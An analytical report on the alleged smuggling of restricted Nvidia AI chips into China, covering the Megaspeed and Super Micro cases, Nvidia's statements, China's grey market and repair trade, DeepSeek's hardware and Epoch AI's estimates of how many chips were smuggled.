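Counts at Megaspeed's sites came to only about 86,000 chips. At the same average price, the other 50,000 would be worth about $1.7 billion. Investigators would expect such a gap if Megaspeed had sent part of its stock to China, but it does not prove smuggling, since some of the 50,000 may have been in transit, in storage or at sites that nobody counted.

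The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its no-sale list in June 2025, according to AP. Fortune reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators Nvidia did this because Megaspeed would not open some boxes. The US government has since blacklisted the company.

Reuters saw internal records with 110 entries for computing deals between Megaspeed and its customers, including a unit of Alibaba. The entries total about $13.3 billion, but Reuters cautioned that some may overlap and that the records do not show whether Megaspeed delivered the services. The caution seems justified, because the total is almost three times the known value of the hardware. Renting a server for several years can cost more than buying it, but three times as much would be high.

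Renting chips outside China was generally lawful before November 2026, so the Alibaba agreements are not in themselves evidence of smuggling. They would matter to a smuggling case if the servers they cover were in China. Bloomberg has reported that a data centre in Shanghai contains Nvidia Blackwell-generation chips. The United States has never licensed the main Blackwell data-centre chips for China, so if the report is right, someone smuggled them.

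A cloud company would make a much more convincing front than a real estate agency in Tampa, because it has an obvious reason to order tens of thousands of chips and Chinese customers can pay it openly. Payments from China are strong evidence against ALX Solutions, but the same payments to Megaspeed could be ordinary fees for renting its servers. An investigator would have to find the servers to tell which they were.

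### The December 2026 indictment

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed an indictment that supersedes the one from March and adds a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, the owner and chief executive of a Chinese electronics company. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), describes the diversion as partly "on Behalf of Megaspeed and its Customers". *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that this appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling.

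Shao allegedly financed the purchase of servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China. Prosecutors say he placed orders through his own companies to hide who they were for. In the indictment, AP reports, prosecutors accuse Megaspeed of helping to send Nvidia technology to China while it "purports to provide legitimate cloud computing services". They have not charged Megaspeed, though the Justice Department has said it is conducting a criminal investigation. Megaspeed said in November that its business was lawful, and it has begun an internal inquiry.

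Jamie McDonald, the US Attorney in Manhattan, said that some of Megaspeed's customers had "ties to the Chinese military". The Justice Department also says that one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Neither statement shows that the armed forces used the chips, because a large Chinese conglomerate can supply the military and still want AI servers for something else.

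Liaw and Shao knew each other by early January 2025, when they were photographed together at a server manufacturer's office in California. Super Micro says it blocked Megaspeed as a customer from February. Around 1 April, Liaw allegedly texted Shao to thank him for "bringing big business". In July he told Shao that Super Micro was starting to take orders for a new allocation of Nvidia servers and asked, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?"

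Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the manufacturer's compliance checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and wrote that the real buyer was Megaspeed. Inquisitr uses AI tools to produce its stories, so its account is weaker evidence than AP's or the court papers. If Liaw's message is genuine, it is the most damaging one, because it would be difficult for him to argue that he didn't know who the servers were for.

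Prosecutors also quote messages about a person they call "Owner-1" of Megaspeed. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Owner-1 is Alice Huang, who led Megaspeed until 2025 and is not related to Jensen Huang. Prosecutors do not name her or accuse her of a crime.

### Is Company-1 Megaspeed?

The Justice Department has not said that Company-1 is Megaspeed. In March it described Company-1 only as "a company based in Southeast Asia", which would fit a Singaporean firm. In its December announcement it named Megaspeed as a party that the diversion served.

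The dates suggest Megaspeed and Company-1 are different companies. Super Micro says it stopped doing business with Megaspeed in February 2025. Prosecutors say servers bought through Company-1 were still going to China in April and May, and that Super Micro audited Company-1's purchases in August. Super Micro's compliance staff are unlikely to have blocked a company in February and then treated it as an approved buyer through the summer.

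Bloomberg's sources identified Company-1 as OBON Corp., a Bangkok company, and said Alibaba was one of several end customers, according to The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the March indictment names neither company and that US authorities had not publicly accused either of wrongdoing.

Alibaba denied the Bangkok allegation, saying that it had no business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers in the case, and that its data centres had never used banned Nvidia chips. The denial does not cover chips rented in another company's data centre, so it is compatible with the Megaspeed agreements that Reuters saw.

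The most likely reading is therefore that Company-1 was one channel and that Megaspeed was among the parties for whom Liaw and Shao allegedly obtained servers, through Company-1, other fronts or both. The public accounts do not give Megaspeed's share of the $2.5 billion or show whether any of the 50,000 chips missing from the counts at Megaspeed's sites were in servers that Company-1 bought.

### The guilty plea and the remaining charges

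Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA* (2026) lists four counts: conspiracy to evade export controls, conspiracy to smuggle goods, conspiracy to defraud the United States, and obstruction of justice. The March indictment had no obstruction count. Prosecutors may have added it because Sun allegedly relabelled the dummy servers for a government inspection.

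Sun's plea establishes that a conspiracy existed and that he took part in it, but a jury may not treat it as proof of another defendant's guilt. Sun could still be an important witness because he allegedly received Liaw's instructions directly.

| Person | Alleged role | Position on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liaw | Directed Company-1's orders and obtained servers for Shao | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
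| Chang | Directed Company-1's orders from Taiwan | Fugitive |
| Sun | Arranged purchases and staged dummy servers | Pleaded guilty in October 2026 |
| Shao | Financed purchases and coordinated shipments to China | Fugitive, believed to be in China |

The export-control charge carries up to 20 years in prison. The smuggling charge and the charge of defrauding the United States each carry up to five. Because prosecutors cannot bring Chang and Shao to court, Liaw's trial may be the only one where they have to prove their allegations.

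Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals" for getting around its controls. This is consistent with the indictment, which describes the compliance team as a victim of the fraud. But the defence is awkward because one of the three co-founded the company and sat on its board.

### Nvidia's changing account

In May 2025 Huang told reporters in Taiwan that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He argued that Nvidia's newest systems were too heavy to smuggle, since one rack weighs nearly two tons. The argument was weak because smugglers can use freight companies. The indictment alleges that half a billion dollars' worth of servers went to China by freight in the weeks before Huang spoke.

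After the New York Times wrote about Megaspeed in October 2025, Nvidia again said that it had found no evidence of diversion. By then, Megaspeed had been on Nvidia's no-sale list for four months. The statement does not contradict the listing, since a company can stop selling to a customer on suspicion alone, but on its own it made Nvidia seem less worried than it was.

Huang changed his general position when he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, two days after House lawmakers had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he told the committee's chairman, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls.

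Huang (2026) was more careful in his written statement, *Statement of Jensen Huang*. He said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it thought "was diverting or would divert" them to China. This claim concerns only what Nvidia believed, so it would still be true if the company had ignored warning signs. Huang also said that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips, and promised to investigate recent reports that it was.

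Oreskovic reports that Huang told the senators diversion was hard to control because it probably happened at the level of Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". This fits the case of Company-1, which bought from Nvidia's customer Super Micro and allegedly supplied buyers in China. It fits Megaspeed less well, because Nvidia had reviewed Megaspeed as a prospective customer. Megaspeed lacked revenue and a clear ownership structure, both classic signs of a front company, but Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, told a House committee that neither had raised serious concerns in that review, according to Reuters' *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026).

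In Taiwan, prosecutors indicted nine people in August, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees, who allegedly helped forge documents for illegal exports (Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), quoting Ars Technica). If the charge is true, at least one Nvidia manager knew more than Huang says the company did.

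Huang has admitted an affair with Alice Huang, which made his private life relevant to the oversight of sales. He testified that it continued after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list. US officials have accused her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. The New York Times reported on 8 December, citing US intelligence sources, that several Megaspeed executives had direct contact with a Chinese spy agency. Huang says he never gave Alice Huang confidential information. The listing is some evidence that the affair did not protect Megaspeed, at least by June 2025, but it is unclear whether the affair affected Nvidia's earlier, more lenient review.

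Huang resigned in November over the affair, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later after President Trump intervened, according to an AP report cited by Inquisitr. Prosecutors have not accused him or Nvidia of a crime. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in television interviews on 6 December that the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. Blanche was speaking about Huang personally, and the department is still investigating Megaspeed.

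Nvidia has since told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that its quarterly report will be late because the company is examining possible export-control violations and reviewing its disclosures. It has also set up a board committee on export controls and created a post for a vice president of global intelligence, in addition to the new compliance officer. Some senators want to subpoena members of Nvidia's board. The Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

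## Who bought the chips inside China, and at what price?

Knowingly sending a restricted chip to China without a licence is a crime under US law, but buying one there is generally legal under Chinese law. Ye, Kirton and Lin (2023), in *Inside China's high-end Nvidia AI chip black market*, found that buying and selling such chips was legal in China. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, adds that repairing them is legal too. Importing them is also lawful if the importer clears customs and pays the taxes, according to Lee and Li, in *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes the trade within China as "just a market", although Western journalists usually call it a black market.

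US law forbids anyone, anywhere, to buy, resell or service goods they know were exported illegally. American agents can't arrest a shopkeeper in Shenzhen, but BIS can blacklist a company, and a trader who travels abroad risks arrest. This is probably why sellers advertise their chips openly but rarely let reporters print their names.

### From single chips to whole servers

In 2023 most sellers were small shops. Ye and colleagues visited SEG Plaza, a skyscraper in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics district, where two vendors offered A100s to customers who asked discreetly. The reporters spoke to ten vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China who could easily get a few A100s, but only one could get an H100. A procurement website listed about 40 sellers of A100s, and others advertised on the Chinese shopping and social media platforms Taobao, Xiaohongshu and Douyin. The customers were mostly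 app developers, start-ups, researchers and gamers. One Hong Kong start-up wanted two to four cards, far too few to train a large language model from scratch.

By 2024 the orders were much larger. The New York Times found dozens of suppliers in Shenzhen, and several traders said customers often ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, according to The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*. One trader showed the reporters evidence of an April 2024 shipment of more than 2,000 chips from Hong Kong to the mainland. The shipment was worth $103 million, or at most about $51,500 per chip.

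The Wall Street Journal found over 70 distributors advertising restricted chips online, many claiming to have dozens available each month. It checked the trade against transaction records, customs filings, photographs and buyers' accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Underground network smuggles Nvidia's AI GPUs into China despite US sanctions*. A Singapore broker known as Brother Jiang avoided large orders because they might attract attention. The two newspapers may therefore have seen different parts of the market, with some traders steadily supplying small customers and others arranging a few very large deals.

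In 2025 sellers were offering ready-to-run server racks. The Financial Times estimated that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips entered China in the three months after Washington restricted the H20 in April. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* says the newspaper based this estimate on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge of the deals. According to Lee and Li, one distributor, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold several hundred systems for nearly $400 million, which would be a large part of the total.

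Much of this trade was in the B200. Nvidia mounts B200s on boards of eight that need a server built around them, so it makes sense to sell the whole machine, whereas an A100 can come as a plug-in card that fits an ordinary server. Sellers also offered testing and after-sales service. Some of the advertised boxes carried the logos of Super Micro and ASUS. Both companies said they did not know how their products had got there, and the Financial Times did not allege that they were involved.

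The H20 restriction may have driven buyers to smuggled B200s, but the dates alone don't prove it. Nvidia had only begun shipping B200s in larger quantities that year, so smugglers would have had more to sell in any case. The B200 was also much better value for training. BNN Bloomberg gives the price of an eight-chip server as more than 3 million yuan with B200s and probably more than 1 million with H20s. A B200 buyer therefore paid about three times as much for 15 times the computing speed, as measured by TPP. But the B200 had only twice the H20's memory bandwidth, which often limits the speed of producing text, so the lawful H20 could be the better buy for that work.

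### What moved the prices

At first, prices fell as the trade grew. The usual mark-up on an A100 was about 100% in 2023. By 2024 larger supply and less panic buying had lowered prices, according to the Wall Street Journal. In spring 2025 an industry executive put the mark-up on banned chips at 30–50%, according to Beven's Economist article *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*. Such a mark-up on the newest chips suggests that many sellers were competing and few shipments were lost on the way.

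Prices rose sharply in 2026 for three reasons, according to the Financial Times, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. First, the United States tightened enforcement in late 2025 and prosecutors brought the Super Micro case in March 2026, after which Taiwan and Malaysia began their own investigations. Second, Chinese customs blocked the H200s that the United States had approved, so buyers could not easily turn to lawful imports. Third, memory chips became more expensive worldwide.

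Many of the A100s in China arrived before the controls and don't need to be smuggled again, yet the price of an A100 server roughly tripled in about half a year, to 600,000 yuan (about $82,000). This means that buyers were short of alternatives. Even at that price, a complete server cost roughly half the $160,000 that eight A100s alone would have cost in 2023.

The price of B300 servers rose again in the autumn, by which time Nvidia was limiting how much computing power its partners abroad could rent to Chinese customers, according to Downing (2026) in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. BIS announced its own limits on remote access on 16 November. Ten days later, B300 servers were openly on sale in China for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price, according to Ferreira (2026) in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

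| Date | Goods | Price in China | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | One A100 | $20,000 | Twice the usual price | Ye and colleagues |
| Mid-2024 | Server with eight Nvidia chips | $300,000 | Not given | Tom's Hardware |
| July 2025 | Server with eight B200s | 3–3.5 million yuan ($420,000–490,000) | 50% above the standard price | Lee and Li |
| June 2026 | A100 server | Up to 600,000 yuan | About 200,000 yuan in late 2025 | Tom's Hardware |
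| June 2026 | Nvidia's own B300 server | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | Nearly $400,000 in the United States | Tom's Hardware |
| Early November 2026 | B300 rack | $2.8 million | Not given | Downing |
| Late November 2026 | B300 server | Up to $3.4 million | Five to six times the US price | Ferreira |

Most of these are asking prices, and sellers may not have found buyers at the highest ones. The mark-ups are harder to compare than the prices because Ferreira's figures imply a US price of about $570,000 to $680,000, well above the $400,000 reported in June. Either American prices had also risen or the two servers had different equipment.

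Outside China, the same chips were becoming easier to get. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers were offering thousands of B300s after the November rule and that rental prices in Asia had dipped. Many of those chips had been meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. Stricter enforcement has made smuggling harder, but smugglers can now earn far more per server from the price difference between the two markets. In July 2025, a 50% mark-up on a B200 server was worth about $150,000. At Ferreira's highest price, the mark-up would be about $2.7 million, before the cost of bribes, transport and lost shipments.

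### Repairs without Nvidia

Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces chips that fail under the warranty, which normally lasts three years, but it can't legally replace or repair restricted chips in China. Buyers there also go without Nvidia's engineers, who help large customers set up their systems and find faults. In 2023, vendors told one Hong Kong customer that there would be no warranty or support. Some sellers also passed off refurbished chips as A100s.

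By July 2025 around a dozen independent companies were repairing Nvidia's AI chips in China, and two of them described their business to BNN Bloomberg. One had repaired gaming graphics cards for 15 years before taking on AI chips in late 2024. It was repairing up to 500 AI chips a month, for 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) each, and had a room for 256 servers where it could test them under the conditions of a customer's data centre. The second could repair up to 200 a month and charged about 10% of a chip's original price. Both worked mainly on H100s. The repairers tested software, mended fans, found faults in circuit boards and memory, and replaced broken parts. GamersNexus found shops that reused components from dead boards.

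Repair demand was rising because some A100s and H100s had been running day and night for years. Industry sources said Nvidia chips generally last two to five years before needing a repair. At that rate, a fifth to a half of all chips would need one each year, and the two firms could together maintain roughly 17,000 to 42,000 chips if they worked at full capacity all year. Some of their customers had lawfully imported chips.

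### Is a smuggled data centre a "losing proposition"?

Nvidia told the Financial Times in 2025 that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically". By June 2026 it was calling them a "dead-end". Nvidia has an interest in making this argument, which discourages buyers and suggests to Washington that smuggling matters little.

In 2025 the economic half of the argument was weak. The buyer of a smuggled B200 server paid 50% more than the standard price. If every chip needed one repair at 10% of its original price, the buyer would have paid about 60% more than a lawful buyer elsewhere, not counting lost working time. The percentage premium on the whole data centre would have been smaller, because electricity and buildings cost the same whether or not the chips are smuggled. Chinese developers could not buy a B200 at the standard price,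 and their lawful alternative from Nvidia, the H20, cost far more per unit of computing speed.

Rental prices also weakened Nvidia's case, because they showed that customers could use its chips cheaply without its help. In 2024 Chinese data centres charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, and US data centres charged about $10, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*, which cites the Financial Times. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many A100s in China were lawful imports and some operators may have been renting at a loss.

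The argument was much stronger by November 2026. An eight-chip server that runs nonstop for four years costs about $1.60 per chip per hour if bought for $450,000, and about $12 if bought for $3.4 million, before electricity and repairs. The Financial Times had found in June that renting Nvidia chips cost at least as much in China as in the United States. However, scarcity caused the high prices, while Nvidia's argument was about service and support.

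How much a company needs Nvidia's technical support depends on how many chips it runs. Nvidia's basic programming software is a free download, and a company with 200 chips can send a broken one to Shenzhen for repair and keep using the rest. In a cluster of several thousand chips, a single failure can stop a training run, and network faults between servers are hard to trace without the manufacturer's help. An operator that large would miss Nvidia's support most, though it could also afford spare servers and its own engineers.

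### Data-centre operators, universities and the state

The Financial Times found that from May 2025 several Chinese distributors were selling B200s to suppliers of data centres that serve AI companies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025). An AI developer that rents a service from one of these data centres may therefore use smuggled chips without appearing in any contract for them. It may not know where the chips came from, because it never sees the import papers.

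Some of the buyers had no obvious connection with AI. The Information describes an electric appliance company in eastern China that ordered 300 servers with eight H100s each for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. A broker in Malaysia arranged for the appliance company to set up a shell company there. An appliance maker is unlikely to need 2,400 H100s for its own work, so it probably meant to rent them out or resell them.

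Bloomberg has reported on a network of Chinese companies with smuggled chips and linked the network to Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed. The chips were reportedly in the Shanghai data centre where Bloomberg had found Blackwell hardware (Moon, 2026, *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips*). Prosecutors have not accused Huang of a crime.

The evidence about state-owned China Telecom is more ambiguous. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava said it had identified 32 B300s in the company's network, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Lava could not tell where the chips physically were. A telecoms company's network may also connect its customers' machines, so the finding does not show that China Telecom bought the chips.

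Universities and state bodies are easier to identify because they publish tenders and contracts. C4ADS found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutions obtained at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips worth $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, an average of about $30,000 per chip. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. The chips were usually a small part of a contract worth millions of dollars, and the sellers were companies without credentials for such sales. As with the shipments through South-East Asia, C4ADS would have missed any contract that mentioned only "servers". Scripps News also found blacklisted universities among the buyers (Yang, 2026, *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*).

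By 2024, The New York Times had identified more than a dozen state organisations, some with military ties, that had bought banned chips. It found that the chips supported research on nuclear weapons, torpedoes and stealth fighters. These purchases matter for the stated purpose of the controls, but they are weak evidence of who bought most of the chips. Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers, and Gate of the Era reportedly sold several hundred servers. Private companies don't have to publish what they buy, so public records make universities and the armed forces look like a larger part of the market than they are.

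### Which chips does DeepSeek have?

DeepSeek's first large stock of chips was lawful. High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that finances it, acquired 10,000 Nvidia chips in 2021, before the export controls began, according to *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled NVIDIA Chips*. The chips were A100s. DeepSeek later wrote that it had trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. In a 2025 *Nature* article, it said it had also used H800s for its reasoning model R1, after preparatory work on A100s. Exporters could sell H800s to China without a licence until October 2023.

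Nvidia's records give some support to DeepSeek's account of its chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, cited them in January 2026 when he complained to the Commerce Department that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical help. The records attributed R1's performance to "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware" for the H800, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026).

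SemiAnalysis, a chip consultancy, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, including perhaps 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with H20s making up most of the rest. Of these, only the H100s would have been restricted from the start. SemiAnalysis did not publish evidence that would let others check this estimate, and some of the chips may have been outside China. Nvidia said in 2025 that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s.

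The most serious allegation concerns Blackwell chips, because US export controls bar their shipment to China. In December 2025 The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells to develop its next model. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips were first installed in data centres in countries that permitted their sale. After companies that make server equipment had inspected them, the servers were taken apart and shipped to China. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* gives a technical motive. Blackwells have hardware that speeds up sparse attention, which DeepSeek uses to save computation by having the model consult only part of the earlier text.

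DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which "seems far-fetched", according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). That objection weakened three months later, when prosecutors in the Super Micro case alleged that smugglers had staged thousands of dummy servers to deceive inspectors. If that is true, moving real servers after an inspection would have been a simpler way to deceive them. But the allegations do not show that DeepSeek received any chips.

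In February 2026 a senior US official, also unnamed, told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, which were probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). DeepSeek again did not respond, and Nvidia declined to comment. The Chinese embassy criticised American export controls but did not address the claim.

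The official's account agrees with The Information's and adds a location. It might be independent confirmation from US intelligence or rest partly on the same sources. Officials in Washington were also arguing at the time about whether to let DeepSeek buy H200s, which gave both sides a reason to talk to reporters. According to Virginia Business, the official predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips from the model and publicly claim to have used Huawei's. If that prediction is right, neither DeepSeek's description of its hardware nor the absence of Nvidia traces in the model can show which chips it used.

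Finding such traces would not show whether the chips were in China either. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in six Chinese AI models in November 2026, and mentions overseas data centres as a possible explanation. A model trained on Blackwells in Malaysia would presumably carry the same signs as one trained in Inner Mongolia, and renting the chips in Malaysia was generally lawful before November 2026.

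## How many chips were smuggled?

Nobody can directly count the restricted chips that reached China, because smugglers hide their shipments and Chinese buyers rarely publish what they own. The most detailed estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) were smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. One H100e is the speed of one H100 on 8-bit numbers, so an A100 counts as about 0.3 and a B200 as about 2.5.

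If the median is right, smuggled chips supplied about 35% of the computing power in China. The share is 19% at the bottom of the range and 57% at the top. Epoch's figures imply that the rest, about 1.2 million H100e, came from chips that China made or lawfully imported. These shares exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Courts have established very little of the estimated smuggling. The Hao Global plea deal covers about 1,776 chips that are believed to have reached China. Public allegations add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. The rest of the estimated total is extrapolated.

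### From allegations to a total

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then find a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends. The diversion route begins with 12 cases from indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts that are known to have failed. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed for 111,000. The calculation is

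smuggled total = alleged total × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that came to light

The researchers assume that about 25% of smuggling came to light. They have no direct evidence for this rate and based it partly on research into other hidden offences, which estimates that about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud is detected. They expect chip smuggling to be detected more often than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments.

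Dividing 282,000 by 0.25 gives 1.13 million H100e, about twice Epoch's median of 530,000 for this route, mainly because Epoch discounts doubtful cases. Prosecutors specified only $510 million of Super Micro servers that reached China, but they said most of Company-1's orders went there, so Epoch assumes a value between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. For Megaspeed, which only journalists had accused at the time, Epoch assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips went to China. It then reduces the total by about 20% to account for inaccurate reporting.

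The midpoints of those ranges are 106,000 H100e for Super Micro, 56,000 for Megaspeed and about 30,000 for the other ten cases combined. Reducing the total by 20% leaves 153,000, and dividing that by 0.25 gives about 610,000. This is still above 530,000, but the midpoints only roughly approximate Epoch's simulation, which also discounts the smaller cases individually.

The table shows how the result changes with the detection rate.

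| Share of smuggling that came to light | H100e without discounts | H100e with discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 260,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

Raising the rate from 10% to 80% multiplies the estimate by eight. With discounts, the estimates run from 190,000 to 1.5 million, almost the same as Epoch's 90% range for this route, 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the rate, which nobody has measured.

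Epoch AI also gives two versions of that number. The main text has a 90% range of 10–80%, and a footnote has 10–60% with a median of 24.5%. The simulation probably used the footnote's range, because the stated median fits it. Models of this kind often use a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and its median is the square root of the product of the range's two ends. That gives 24.5% for a range of 10–60% and 28% for 10–80%. Using 28% would lower the median for this route by about 13%.

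A detection rate of 25% may be too low for a trade with a few very large schemes. If 153,000 H100e is a quarter of the total, about 460,000 remain undetected, more than three times the amount alleged against Super Micro. Small traders could have moved some of that, but few companies can order thousands of servers without attracting attention. But cases can take years to surface. The Earthmade indictment came five months after Epoch's estimate and added more than $300 million of servers from 2023 and 2024. At the price Lui allegedly paid, those servers would contain about 8,500 chips. If the chips were H100s, they would equal 3% of the earlier alleged total.

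### Counting the sellers

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI took most of its inputs from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 paper by Grunewald and Fist for the think tank CNAS. The paper starts from the roughly 70 distributors that the Wall Street Journal found, and assumes that the true number for 2024 was between 38 and 150. The estimate puts each seller's volume at 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

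The middle values on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, which gives 118,000 chips for the year. Epoch assumes that such sellers handle about 82% of smuggled chips, which raises the total to about 144,000. For 2025 it widened the range for the number of sellers to 20–200, because fewer reporters had counted them. It also allowed a seller to move chips at a rate of up to 40,000 a year while the H20 was restricted, to account for a distributor as large as Gate of the Era. The median estimate for both years combined is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

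The weakest input is the number of chips each seller handled. Grunewald and Fist calculate from press reports that the average seller handled about 200 chips a year, but they use this average as the bottom of their range. They reason that single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips show that a few sellers are far larger than the rest. The argument is fair, since one deal of 4,800 chips equals a year's sales for 24 average sellers, but it makes the estimate depend mostly on sellers whom reporters did not meet. If 75 sellers each moved 204 chips in 2024, the total would be about 15,000, compared with 900,000 if they each moved 12,000.

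Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for single cards. Among sellers who stated their stock, those selling servers had about 1,200 chips on average and those selling cards had about 400. At those averages, the listings would total about 98,000 chips, which is close to the model's estimate. But they warn that some listings were probably fake and that two sellers may have been advertising the same stock.

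The Financial Times reported $1 billion in sales during three months of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. At that pace, a full year would bring 176,000 H100e, slightly below the bottom of Epoch's range for 2025. The newspaper described its figure as a minimum, so this does not refute Epoch's estimate, but reaching the median for 2025 would require sales at almost three times the pace the newspaper documented.

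### Why the combined median is so high

Epoch AI's published combined median is 660,000, even though it gives more weight to the diversion route, with a median of 530,000, than to the resale route, with a median of 700,000. A reader would expect that weighting to produce a combined median below 615,000, the halfway point.

This happens because the simulation combines the routes by repeatedly drawing a random value from each distribution and taking a weighted average. Both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging lets those values raise more of the results. For example, suppose two estimates are each equally likely to be 300, 500 or 1,000, so both have a median of 500. Averaging one draw from each gives nine equally likely results, with a median of 650: 300, 400, 400, 500, 650, 650, 750, 750 and 1,000. The extremes also become rarer, so the combined range is narrower.

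If both routes follow lognormal distributions and the diversion route gets 60% of the weight, independent draws give a median of about 660,000 and a range of about 290,000 to 1.5 million. These figures almost exactly match those Epoch published.

Independent draws are hard to justify because the two routes estimate the same quantity and share some evidence. Five of the cases appear in both lists. The Financial Times also saw Super Micro's products on sale in China in the same months that prosecutors say the company's servers were going there. If one estimate is too high, the other may well be too high for the same reason, and averaging them will not cancel the error. Picking one of the two routes at random in each round, with the same 60% weight, would give a median of about 590,000 and a range of about 190,000 to 1.9 million. This wider range better reflects the evidence.

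Epoch's own range leaves slightly more than a 5% chance that the true total is 300,000 or fewer, and the wider range leaves a larger chance. Epoch nevertheless describes a total above 300,000 as "almost certain".

### What if Super Micro and Megaspeed overlap?

The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up about 89% of the alleged total. Epoch AI counted them separately because Company-1 and Megaspeed appeared to be different companies, and press reports had named Nvidia and the server maker Aivres as Megaspeed's suppliers. The December 2026 indictment then linked the two cases.

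Whatever the connection between the cases, Epoch counted a Super Micro server twice only if Megaspeed imported it and Nvidia then did not find it at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed's imports probably did not include the servers that Shao allegedly ordered through his own companies, so the overlap between the two totals is more likely to be small than large.

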